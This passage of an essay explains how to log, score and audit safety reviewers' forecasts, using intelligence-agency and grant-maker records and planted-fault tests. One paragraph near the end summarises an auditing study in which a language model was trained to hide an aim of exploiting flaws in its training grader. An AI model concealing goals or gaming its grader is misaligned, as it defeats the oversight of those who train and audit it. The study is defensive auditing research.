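| Seven ranges from the 2015 official guidance, narrower at the extremes | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The figures for the best forecasters are huge partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If someone gives an event a 2 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25 per cent, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, raises the error to 0.0625, more than 150 times as large.

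Ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy when limited to seven well-defined phrases. But this method works only if every reader knows exactly which range each phrase covers, and Kent's colleagues did not know even when they had chosen the phrase themselves. Safety decisions also often depend on small differences between low probabilities. If a launch is worth postponing only when the risk exceeds 5 per cent, the word "remote" is of little use to a manager if it covers 0 to 14 per cent.

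A reviewer may not be able to tell a 1 per cent chance from a 4 per cent chance. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts in that lowest range to a single figure, the average error rose by 3.4 per cent, but the median change was a slight improvement. The best forecasters lost accuracy on both the average and the median. A reviewer therefore needs a track record before managers put much weight on such fine distinctions.

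Giving numbers can also expose a disagreement worth discussing. In 2011 the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama's advisers gave figures ranging from 35 to 95 per cent. He wondered whether such numbers "disguised uncertainty", but they led him to ask why the advisers differed. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, whose figure was 60 per cent, explained that the mistake over Iraq's weapons had made him warier of circumstantial evidence.

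### Events that a stranger could check

A precise probability is useless if nobody can tell whether the event happened. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of it meant. "Will the release cause problems?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a problem.

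They also invented an intelligence estimate that fails. Its imaginary author expects North Korea to continue its threats but sees a possibility of "sharp policy shifts in either a confrontational or conciliatory direction". The author could claim to have foreseen a nuclear attack, economic reform or no change at all.

A prediction's deadline matters as much as the event it predicts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that forecasters whose predictions seem to have failed often argue that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, describes how American military planners assumed in 2013 that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse, while the red team on which Gerber had served argued that it could last longer. It fell in December 2024. Writing "by the end of 2014"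 instead of "soon" would have prevented a planner from claiming to have been right in the end.

### A complete entry

The invented entry below concerns a company that sells accounting software. It plans to release a feature that pays customers' suppliers automatically.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and decision | 15 February 2027: whether to release automatic payments to all 40,000 customers on 1 March |
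| Feared event | The feature pays the same invoice twice for at least 100 customers |
| Deadline | 31 May 2027 |
| Who decides whether it happened | An accountant who has not seen the forecasts, using the refund records |
| Probability if the plan goes ahead | 12% |
| Probability if the plan changes | 3%, if only 2,000 customers get the feature for the first four weeks |
| Evidence seen | Test report of 10 February, with 2 double payments in 5,000 simulated network failures; the reviewer has not seen the bank's error records |
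| Recommended action | Start with 2,000 customers |
| What would change the reviewer's mind | No double payments in 50,000 more simulated failures would lower the 12% to 2% and end the objection; a double payment with a new cause would raise it to 30% |
| Intermediate event | At least one confirmed double payment by 8 March: 45% if the plan goes ahead |
| Manager's separate forecast | 4% if the plan goes ahead, 2% if it changes |
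| Decision and reason | Release to everyone; the manager expects an existing invoice check to catch most double payments |

A reviewer with the same worry might instead have written a memo like this: "Testing has been broadly encouraging, although some payment issues could emerge in real-world conditions. The team may wish to consider a more gradual release if circumstances allow." The reviewer could then claim good judgement either way, by pointing to the payment issues if 3,000 customers paid twice or to the encouraging tests if none did.

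The entry also shows what the reviewer and the manager disagree about. Suppose the feared event would cost the company £500,000 and the slower start would cost £20,000. On the reviewer's figures, starting slowly cuts the risk by 9 percentage points and avoids an expected loss of £45,000, so it is worthwhile. On the manager's figures, it avoids an expected loss of only £10,000, which is less than the slower start would cost. They can agree about the costs and still reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much starting slowly reduces the risk. More simulated failures could settle much of the argument before the release, so the entry needs to state what evidence would change the reviewer's mind.

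Two probabilities are necessary because advice compares courses of action. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, explains that decisions at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also rely on judgements about what will happen if it makes a grant and if it does not. Only the forecast for the chosen course can be checked directly. If the accounting company starts with 2,000 customers, nobody should mark the 12 per cent forecast for the other course right or wrong.

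The manager should write down a forecast and an intended decision before reading the reviewer's advice, since the advice could influence both. Tetlock and Mellers similarly suggest that officials who doubt an intelligence estimate could give their own probabilities and say what would change their minds. Without the manager's forecasts, the log can show that the reviewer was often wrong but not whether the manager would have done better alone.

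The reviewer also needs to record every approval. In the earlier example of 200 releases, a log of only objections would omit the three incidents the reviewer missed and the 177 releases the reviewer passed that went well. The entry for an approval can be brief, such as a 1 per cent chance of a defined incident within 90 days and a recommendation to release, but the reviewer must make it before the release.

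### Making the log hard to alter

The log needs a time stamp from a system that neither the reviewer nor the manager controls, because an author can change a date typed into a document. Someone outside both their teams, such as an internal auditor or an outside firm, should keep the master copy. If the reviewer changes a forecast, the new figure goes into a new dated entry and the old entry stays.

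A cryptographic fingerprint lets an outsider confirm later that a confidential entry has not changed, without reading it when it is recorded. The fingerprint is a short string of letters and digits that a standard program calculates from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same string, and changing even one digit gives a different one. With a modern method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The reviewer sends the string to the outsider, who records when it arrived. If a dispute arises, the outsider can recalculate the fingerprint from the original file and compare it with the string the reviewer sent.

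This leaves a few ways to cheat. Someone could guess a very short entry by calculating the fingerprints of all the likely percentages and looking for a match, so the program should add a long random string to the entry before making the fingerprint. A reviewer could also deposit one forecast of 2 per cent and another of 90, then reveal whichever looks better. To prevent this, the custodian should number the entries and link each to a particular decision. Including the previous entry's fingerprint in the next one makes a missing entry easy to detect.

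Fingerprints cannot prevent biased scoring of outcomes. Prieto (2022) acknowledges in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that the person who makes a forecast at Open Philanthropy typically also scores it. That person usually knows the grant best, but may subconsciously resolve an ambiguous case in their own favour. In a safety log, the reviewer and manager could supply the documents, and someone who has not seen their forecasts could decide whether the event happened. A second person could do the same for a sample of entries. If the two often disagree, the events need clearer definitions.

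### What two grant-makers found

Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* reports that the organization began recording numerical forecasts about its own decisions in early 2016. Its staff form is much simpler than the entry above, with fields for a prediction, a probability, a date and a later score. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, and Prieto judged them reasonably well calibrated overall, meaning events happened about as often as forecast.

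Predictions at the extremes looked less accurate. When staff gave events a 0 to 10 per cent chance, their forecasts averaged 6 per cent, but 12 per cent of the events happened. Events they thought more than 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight such predictions. The low forecasts are more relevant to safety, because an organisation that made the same error would accept risks about twice as large as it thought.

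Missing scores were a bigger problem. Of the 1,345 predictions ready to be scored, staff had marked only 743 true or false, labelled 115 "not assessed" and not yet scored the other 487. Many were waiting for a grant to come up for renewal, so Prieto warns against treating the missing scores as a random sample. A safety log would have a similar gap if managers checked only the releases they planned to extend.

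A forecast can also be impossible to check on time if it depends on the forecaster's own unfinished work, as the charity evaluator GiveWell found. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Likely events happened a little less often than researchers had forecast, and unlikely ones a little more often. But some forecasts were about analyses that GiveWell had not finished by the deadline. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60 per cent chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a water programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving cash, but it had made no new estimate by then. The sample entry avoids this problem by using refund records, which the company will keep whether or not anyone studies the release.

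GiveWell also compares the results of whole grants with its original expectations. In one of these "lookbacks", it found that an initial $17 million grant for childhood vaccinations was about twice as cost-effective as first estimated. It would have missed that error if it had reviewed only disappointing grants. Lookbacks can contain mistakes too, and GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* includes a correction to its first published analysis.

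These examples show that busy staff can keep a log and learn from it, but not that logging led to better grants. Prieto describes better decisions as a hope. Grant-makers also usually want the predicted event to happen, whereas safety reviewers predict events that everyone wants to prevent.

Gerber proposes linking forecasts more directly to safety review. A forecast would trigger a red-team review when it suggests that an important assumption in a military plan no longer holds. Planners would have to present the findings to commanders and record their reasons for rejecting any. This addresses a problem Gerber saw on the red team at US Central Command, where planners acknowledged the team's alternative scenarios but had no clear process for putting them into formal plans. A planner who dislikes reviews could still avoid one by keeping the forecast just below the trigger. Using forecasts from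 people outside the planning team would make that harder.

### What logging encourages people to do

Reviewers who expect blame for a missed danger have a reason to warn about everything. Tetlock and Mellers describe how intelligence agencies lower their threshold for warnings after missing an event, then raise it again after critics accuse them of giving false alarms. Changing the threshold doesn't make the agencies better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones.

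A log of predicted probabilities shows when a reviewer overstates risk. If a reviewer gives each of 100 releases a 20 per cent chance of an incident and only three have one, the estimates were far too high. Scoring rules can penalise estimates that are too high or too low. They can also reveal a reviewer who hedges by giving every release the same average risk.

Separating the forecast from the recommendation removes one motive for exaggerating the risk. A reviewer who considers a 2 per cent risk intolerable can write 2 per cent and still recommend delay. The manager can then challenge the reviewer's caution without wondering whether the figure was inflated. This will work only if managers accept honest low figures. If they punish the reviewer whenever something forecast at 2 per cent happens, the reviewer will give a higher figure next time.

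Fear of punishment may also keep people from taking part. Tetlock and colleagues report that, for an earlier study, Tetlock had to promise 284 experts anonymity before they would cooperate. A company could show individual records only to the person concerned and give managers the results for the whole team. That protects dissenters, but it makes it harder for managers to know whose warnings deserve the most weight. A reasonable compromise is to reveal an individual's record only after many entries, and to publish the managers' records on the same terms.

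Lawsuits are a harder problem. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, presented almost 500 people eligible for jury service with cases involving corporate risk. They awarded punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating the victim, more often if the company had systematically weighed risks against costs. Even a sound analysis did not make punishment less likely. Companies that put a higher value on life faced larger awards, because participants used that value as a starting point. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, blames the courts' hostility towards such analyses for General Motors' failure to think systematically about safety, and proposes legal protection for the analyses.

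Those jurors were judging trade-offs between money and safety, which may provoke more anger than a forecast alone. Still, a lawyer suing the company would want to show a jury that a manager had overridden a 12 per cent warning. Before starting a log, a company should take legal advice and decide how long to keep entries, because deleting them after an accident would look like a cover-up and could be illegal. Without a log, the company could still face old emails and witnesses whose memories have changed. A dated forecast from the manager, with reasons, could help defend a reasonable decision, but Viscusi's results give little support for assuming that jurors would reward the company for recording it.

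The worst events are too rare to test forecasts of them. If each of 200 releases has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about an 82 per cent chance that none will. Someone reading the log could not distinguish a reviewer who correctly estimated 1 in 1,000 from one who said 1 in 10,000.

Reviewers therefore need to forecast more frequent events that could lead to the catastrophe. Depending on the system, these might include a failed safeguard, an emergency withdrawal or a fault that reaches a stated number of users. The single double payment in the sample entry is one such event. If reviewers define these events in advance, an outsider can check a later claim that "it almost happened", which might otherwise be only an excuse.

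The reviewer should separately estimate how likely an intermediate event is to become a catastrophe. That estimate may remain untested for years, and a reviewer who is good at predicting failed safeguards may not be good at making it. Keeping the two estimates separate at least lets a manager see which part of the forecast the reviewer has a track record in.

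## Scoring a reviewer's record of warnings

Once a log contains enough settled forecasts, someone has to use them to judge the reviewer. The obvious method is to count how often the reviewer was right. Intelligence services tried this long before anyone kept a proper log, and their results depended heavily on what they counted.

### The search for a batting average

In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee counted 25 assessments as correct, 3 as incorrect and 8 as still open. The success rate is 69 per cent if the open cases count as failures and 89 per cent if they are excluded. The tally omitted the Berlin blockade and the North Korean attack, and adding them as failures lowers the rates to 66 and 83 per cent.

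Some cases remained unresolved because the committee had set no deadline. In March 1950 it had to estimate when the Soviet Union would feel ready to risk a major war. Riehle notes that the committee thought war unlikely before 1952 but gave no end date, so the assessment could have applied to the rest of the Cold War. The pattern of errors was more useful than the count. All three incorrect assessments concerned China, and the evaluators attributed the errors to a lack of intercepted communications and a poor understanding of the Chinese leaders.

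In 1955 the American Office of National Estimates began "validity studies" of its own past judgements. Readers kept asking its director, Sherman Kent, how often the office was right. The studies sorted the judgements into those that were right, those that were wrong and those that nobody could settle, but they never produced an average.

Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, tried to calculate the average accuracy of the office's estimates and found it impossible. *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* (Smith, 1969) gives several reasons. The estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements, most of them easy. Even if 95 per cent were right, Smith doubted that the office should be proud, because the average would mean about as much as a professional team's record against amateurs. Counting only the important judgements would help, but people disagree about which those are. Senior readers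 tended to judge all the estimates by two or three that had struck them.

Many judgements could not be marked right or wrong. An estimate might predict how other countries would respond to an action that the United States never took. It was also unclear whether a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles was wrong if there turned out to be 510. Smith took "probably" to mean a 60 or 65 per cent chance, and he wondered whether to mark an estimate as 60 per cent wrong when a "probable" event failed to happen.

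A log that states each probability and defines each event ends the arguments about "probably" and the ten extra missiles, and a suitable score can allow for easy questions. But a log cannot show whether a forecast about an action nobody took was right, or whether a warning prevented an event. It also helps only if people keep it properly. Riehle cites a 2016 American evaluation that found 87 per cent of the intelligence agencies' forecasts accurate, but classed 45 per cent of all judgements as unclear.

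### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score replaces "right" and "wrong" with the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the reviewer gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some researchers, including Mellers, Stone and colleagues in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, use a version that runs from 0 to 2. A 75 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.0625 on the scale used here and 0.125 on theirs, so scores on the two scales can't be compared directly.

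The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is p and the reviewer writes q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The reviewer can't change p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (q − p)², is smallest when q equals p. A reviewer who believes the risk is 10 per cent but writes 30 per cent to get attention therefore expects to add 0.04 to the error.

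A single Brier score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. To find out, an assessor can group together all the forecasts that used the same probability and split the score into three parts:

B = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error.

Outcome variance is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of all the events that happened. It measures how hard the events are to predict from the base rate alone. Discrimination is the average of (ōₖ − ō)², where ōₖ is the share of events in group k that happened, and each group is weighted by its size. It is high if the reviewer separated dangerous cases from safe ones. Calibration error is the average of (fₖ − ōₖ)², where fₖ is the probability the reviewer stated for group k.

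Suppose a reviewer gives 10 releases a 10 per cent chance of an incident and another 10 a 60 per cent chance. No release in the low group has an incident, and 4 in the high group do. The base rate is 4 in 20, so the outcome variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The two groups' incident rates, 0 and 40 per cent, each differ from the base rate by 20 percentage points, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. The forecasts were too high by 10 points in one group and 20 in the other, so the calibration error is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. The Brier score is 0.16 − 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.145.

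The table compares this reviewer with three others who forecast the same 20 releases.

| Forecasts for the low and high groups | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| 20% for every release | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 40% and 90% | 0.04 | 0.205 | 0.325 |
| 0% and 40% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.120 |

The alarmist in the third row scores twice as badly as someone who only repeats the base rate, yet sorts the releases just as well as the first reviewer. The alarmist's forecasts are still useful because a manager who knows the record can adjust them downwards. A forecast of 20 per cent for every release gives the manager no way to tell which ones are riskier.

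Brier scores for rare events look misleadingly good. In the running example, 5 of the developer's 188 releases caused a serious incident. A reviewer who wrote "0 per cent" every time would score 0.027, which looks very good but is slightly worse than the outcome variance of 0.026. Assessors should compare reviewers only on the same set of releases and always report the outcome variance beside the score.

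### The Canadian record

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is the fullest published test of working intelligence analysts. It examined reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts probabilities, choosing from nine values between 0/10 and 10/10. Two outside experts determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90 per cent of the 50 forecasts that both assessed.

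The 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis had a Brier score of 0.074. The outcome variance was 0.240, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the analysts couldn't have done well by repeating a base rate. Discrimination was 0.182, so the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes. In an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, the best political experts' forecasts explained about 20 per cent. Ninety-four per cent of the Canadian forecasts were on the right side of even odds. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

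The calibration error was only 0.016, and it came mainly from underconfidence. Events given a high probability happened more often than the analysts forecast, and events given a low probability happened less often. The underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that a professional norm of caution explains the underconfidence.

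Mandel and Barnes also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards by making them more extreme, such as changing 75 per cent to 90 and 10 per cent to 0. This cut the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other organisations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Safety reviewers have a further reason to be careful, because if a release is worth holding at any risk above 5 per cent, changing a reviewer's 10 per cent to 0 removes the grounds for holding it. An average improvement across 1,514 forecasts would not make up for losing the few warnings that mattered.

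The main analysis leaves out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, which were too vague to settle, and the 16 per cent of forecasts that had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes tested whether leaving these out made the analysts look more accurate than they were. The Brier score rose to 0.090 when they gave the unclear outcomes partial scores, and to 0.097 when they treated the forecasts without numbers as 50 per cent, but both scores are still good.

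The main dispute is over how hard the questions were. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that more than half of the forecasts received near-perfect scores of 0 or 0.01. Almost all concerned events less than a year away, while the experts in Tetlock's earlier study had often looked five years ahead or more. Experts had classed 55 per cent of the Canadian questions as "harder", but they did so after the events, when hindsight could make a difficult question look easy. Tetlock and Mellers also question what standard of difficulty "harder" was measured against.

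Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, followed up with a study of 3,622 forecasts. They could code only 2,013, by translating the words that expressed probability into numbers. The other 44 per cent were too imprecise, a larger share than in the first study. The coded forecasts were again accurate and underconfident. The reports' most important judgements were as accurate as the rest, which is some evidence that trivial questions had not inflated the results. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this work and found that much of the accuracy disappears if readers interpret the probability words in their own way.

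The Canadian studies show that professional analysts can be very accurate over short periods and that an agency can measure their accuracy, but they can't show how well a safety reviewer would predict rare accidents. A score of 0.074 was impressive for events about as uncertain as coin tosses. It would be poor for the developer's 188 releases, where a reviewer who knew nothing could score 0.027.

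### What each kind of error costs

The Brier score gives equal weight to predicting too much danger and too little, but for warnings the two errors have very different consequences. Tetlock and Mellers write that analysts "who were only wrong once and missed World War III" should not expect public praise.

The threshold for objecting depends on those costs, as in the rule for acting on a weather forecast. If an incident has probability p and cost L, and holding the release costs K and removes the risk, the reviewer should object when the expected loss exceeds the cost of holding:

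pL > K, or p > K/L.

In the earlier example, the incident cost is 100 and the holding cost is 5, so the threshold is 5 per cent. If holding the release reduces the risk to r rather than eliminating it, the reviewer should object when (p − r)L > K.

The same threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. A false alarm wastes the holding cost of 5. A miss costs 95, because the company loses 100 when it could have spent 5. A miss is 19 times as expensive, so a reviewer should accept up to 19 false alarms to prevent one miss.

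Suppose 10 of 200 proposed releases would cause an incident, and an assessor could somehow see how each one would turn out, including those the company held back. The table compares four reviewers whose advice the company always follows.

| Reviewer | Objections | Incidents prevented | Incidents missed | Verdicts that proved right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 1,000 |
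| Objects rarely | 10 | 6 | 4 | 96% | 450 |
| Objects often | 40 | 9 | 1 | 84% | 300 |
| Always objects | 200 | 10 | 0 | 5% | 1,000 |

The reviewer who rarely objects has the most accurate verdicts, but the one who often objects saves the company more money. This ranking depends on the cost of holding a release. If that cost were 10 instead of 5, the two would tie at 500, and at any higher cost the reviewer who rarely objects would be better. An organisation that has never estimated the cost of holding a release therefore can't tell whether its reviewer objects too often.

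If errors on real incidents counted 19 times as much in the Brier score, the score would no longer reward honesty. A reviewer who believed the risk was 5 per cent would get the best expected score by writing 50 per cent, and the manager would no longer know what the reviewer thought. It is better to score the probability neutrally and weigh the harm of each kind of error afterwards, when judging the recommendation. Tetlock and Mellers propose a similar division for intelligence agencies. The agencies would stay neutral but show their overseers how the scores change under different weights. Officials who cannot tolerate even a 1 per cent chance of a miss could then defend that position in public instead of pressing analysts for higher estimates.

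The American estimate of September 1962 on Soviet missiles in Cuba shows why the separation matters. Smith thinks it was probably meant to say that the Soviet Union was unlikely to deploy missiles, but that the danger was grave enough for the government to prepare for it. He supposes that even if the estimate had said this clearly, it would have been counted as wrong once the missiles appeared. With separate entries for the forecast and the advice, an assessor could deduct points for a forecast of, say, 15 per cent and still give full credit for the advice to prepare.

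Early warnings can be scored for accuracy even when the reviewer is unsure. Warnings of a 10 per cent risk are accurate if one in ten such dangers materialises. Some critics reject accuracy scores for this kind of work. MITRE, an American research organisation, records the objection that analysts who wait until they are confident will warn too late, so less accurate early warnings are more useful. This is a good reason to warn early, but a weak argument against scoring. Acting early is also often cheaper, which lowers the level of risk that justifies it. If an early pause costs 2 per cent of the loss it would prevent, instead of 5 per cent, a reviewer should recommend it at any risk above 2 per cent.

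### How blame moves the threshold

Blame for the latest failure can raise or lower a reviewer's threshold for issuing a warning, as it does in intelligence agencies. Critics attacked American intelligence for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of September 2001, then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq.

Tetlock and Mellers analyse these swings with signal detection theory, which separates a forecaster's skill from the forecaster's willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose a reviewer rates the danger of each release and objects to any rated above a cut-off. Dangerous releases tend to get higher ratings than safe ones, but the ratings of the two groups overlap. Lowering the cut-off therefore catches more dangerous releases but also stops more safe ones. The table assumes the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, with the two averages 1.5 standard deviations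 apart in the first two rows and 2.5 in the last.

| Reviewer | Dangerous releases that draw an objection | Safe releases that draw an objection |
|---|---|---|
| After blame for false alarms | 50% | 7% |
| After blame for a miss | 93% | 50% |
| With better evidence or methods | 84% | 7% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in the first two rows. A manager who looks only at the next few dangerous releases would see the share caught rise from 50 to 93 per cent after the miss, and might credit a new training course. Only the rise in objections to safe releases shows that the reviewer has become quicker to object, not more skilled. In the last row, the reviewer catches many more dangerous releases than in the first without objecting to any more safe ones, which critics on both sides should welcome.

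Overseers have political reasons to avoid choosing a threshold. Tetlock and Mellers observe that few politicians want to admit that they would tolerate any chance of missing an attack with a radiological bomb. Taken literally, zero tolerance would require endless false alarms. An executive puts a reviewer in much the same position by saying that "safety always comes first" and then complaining when the reviewer delays a launch over a small risk.

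A long record lets people hold a reviewer accountable for results without this swing. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability during a ten-month tournament. Earlier research had suggested that making people answer for outcomes harms their judgement, but Chang and colleagues found long-term benefits. However, the forecasters answered many questions, whereas a safety reviewer may face an angry inquiry over a single judgement.

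### The reviewer against the manager

A reviewer can have an excellent score and still add nothing if the manager would have forecast just as well alone. The fairest comparison is therefore with the manager's forecasts in the log. An assessor calculates both Brier scores on the same releases, so that neither person benefits from easier questions, and subtracts one from the other.

In the sample log entry about automatic payments, the reviewer put the chance of double payments at 12 per cent and the manager put it at 4 per cent. If double payments happen, the reviewer's squared error is 0.774, much lower than the manager's 0.922. If they do not, the reviewer's is 0.014, slightly higher than the manager's 0.002. Over many disagreements like this one, the reviewer will have the lower total error if the event happens more than 8 per cent of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

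This makes single comparisons unreliable. Even if the reviewer's 12 per cent is exactly right, the manager has an 88 per cent chance of getting the better score on any one release. After 50 independent releases with the same two forecasts, the reviewer has only about a 73 per cent chance of being ahead. A manager's mental tally of "the times I overruled safety and nothing happened" is therefore very weak evidence.

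### What eight overridden objections can show

A reviewer's record can look impressive and still prove little, as the 200 proposed releases show. Of the 8 releases that went ahead over the reviewer's objection, 2 (25 per cent) caused a serious incident, compared with 3 (1.7 per cent) of the 180 that drew no objection. The incident rate was 15 times as high when the reviewer had objected.

The 25 per cent rests on two incidents, too few to show how much foresight the reviewer had. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. It runs from about 3 to 65 per cent for 2 incidents in 8 releases, and from about 0.3 to 5 per cent for 3 in 180. The releases the reviewer objected to could be ones that fail more often than not, or ones only slightly more dangerous than the rest.

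The difference between the groups is probably not pure luck. If the 5 incidents had fallen at random among the 188 releases, at least 2 would have landed in the group of 8 only about 1.5 per cent of the time. But this evidence is fragile. If an engineer had happened to prevent one of those two incidents, the corresponding figure would be 16 per cent, and we couldn't rule out chance.

The company also needs to know whether the objections justified stopping a release. If the threshold is a 5 per cent incident rate, a rate of 25 per cent is well above it. But the interval includes rates below the threshold, so 8 cases are too few to tell. Estimating a rate near 25 per cent to within 10 points either way would take about 72 overridden objections. At 8 per 200 proposals, that would require 1,800 proposals.

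The 8 releases are also not a random sample of the 20. Managers probably overrode the objections they found least convincing and accepted the others, so the incident rate among all 20 might have been higher. It might also have been lower, if managers often held back releases for reasons unrelated to the danger.

### Telling skill from luck

Organisations often want to know which of several reviewers is best, but finding out takes more forecasts than most people expect. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Each forecaster had a fixed typical error in estimating those probabilities. When one forecaster's typical error was 5 percentage points smaller than another's, such as 10 points against 15, the better one won only about 75 per cent of the time. With a 10-point advantage, the better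 one won around 90 per cent of the time.

Picking the winner from a crowd is much less reliable. In one simulation, Aldous entered 300 forecasters with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in true accuracy, and the best forecaster never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same scores. The less accurate ones strayed in different directions, and a few happened to stray towards what occurred.

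If each of 100 events has a 50 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster says 50 per cent every time and always has a total squared error of 25. Someone who randomly says 40 or 60 per cent has an expected total of 26, but luck moves that total by about 1 either way, so this person beats the perfect forecaster about 15 per cent of the time. With enough such people in the contest, one of them will almost certainly win.

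Aldous admits that his model makes an important unrealistic assumption, which is that forecasters' errors are independent. People who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. When he started the range of errors at 15 points instead of 0, the winners did tend to be among the better forecasters, though less reliably than intuition suggests. Forecasting skill also seems to last. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, and found their accuracy surprisingly consistent.

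Safety reviewers will usually make fewer forecasts than this, and about rarer events. One hundred releases that each have a 2 per cent risk produce about two incidents, which provide far less evidence of a reviewer's skill than 100 questions with probabilities spread between 5 and 95 per cent. A company with six reviewers should therefore be slow to promote the one with the best score or dismiss the one with the worst. It would do better to score the whole team and use forecasts of the smaller, more common events that can lead to an accident.

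### Planting faults on purpose

A planted-fault test is another way to score reviewers when there are too few incidents. The organiser hides faults in the material and counts how many a reviewer finds. The test gives results within days, and the organiser knows the faults were there, whereas with a real release it can be unclear whether the danger existed.

Airports do this routinely. Some X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. Authorities also send undercover testers through checkpoints, which lets them measure detection without waiting for real attackers. ABC News reported in 2015 that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of 4 per cent. Seventy attempts are enough to establish that the rate was very low,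 since the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 12 per cent.

Medical journals have tested their reviewers in a similar way. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers papers that each contained nine major errors, inserted deliberately. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors, or 29 per cent. If two reviewers worked independently and every error were equally hard to find, together they would catch about half. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors.

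Anthropic has applied the idea to an AI model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit known flaws in the automated system that grades a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three that found it could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

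A detection rate of 3 in 4 has a 95 per cent interval of about 19 to 99 per cent, so the exercise is weak evidence of how often such teams succeed. It is more useful as a hint that limited access makes detection harder. A developer that gives outside assessors only a chat window should not take their failure to find a hidden aim as strong evidence that there is none. But only one team had such limited access, so nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to the restriction rather than to the team or bad luck.

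Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an organiser plants 20 faults in a release, and the reviewer finds 12 of them along with 6 genuine ones. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of both kinds, the release had about 10 genuine faults, and about 4 remain. But the catch rate for genuine faults is often lower, because organisers can plant only the faults they can imagine. A reviewer who is excellent at finding familiar kinds of fault may be unable to spot a new kind, and the estimate of 4 would then be far too low.

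Tests can also make reviewers look better than they are. In a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 in 100 did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. A test with a fault in every second file may therefore greatly overstate how well a reviewer performs in routine work. Planting a few faults in routine work gives a more realistic figure, but collecting enough cases takes longer.

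The organiser also needs clean files, because a reviewer who flags every page will find every planted fault. The test doesn't measure whether the reviewer can estimate how likely a fault is to cause harm, or can persuade a manager who wants to launch soon. Someone must also keep a secret list of the planted faults and remove them all before the release, because any that remain could cause an incident.

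## Measuring whether advice changed the decision

Forecasts and planted faults can measure how much a reviewer knew and how much they can find, but not what managers would have done without the advice. Intelligence agencies have been trying to learn this for seventy years, mostly by tracking what happens to their reports after delivery.

### Tracking where reports end up

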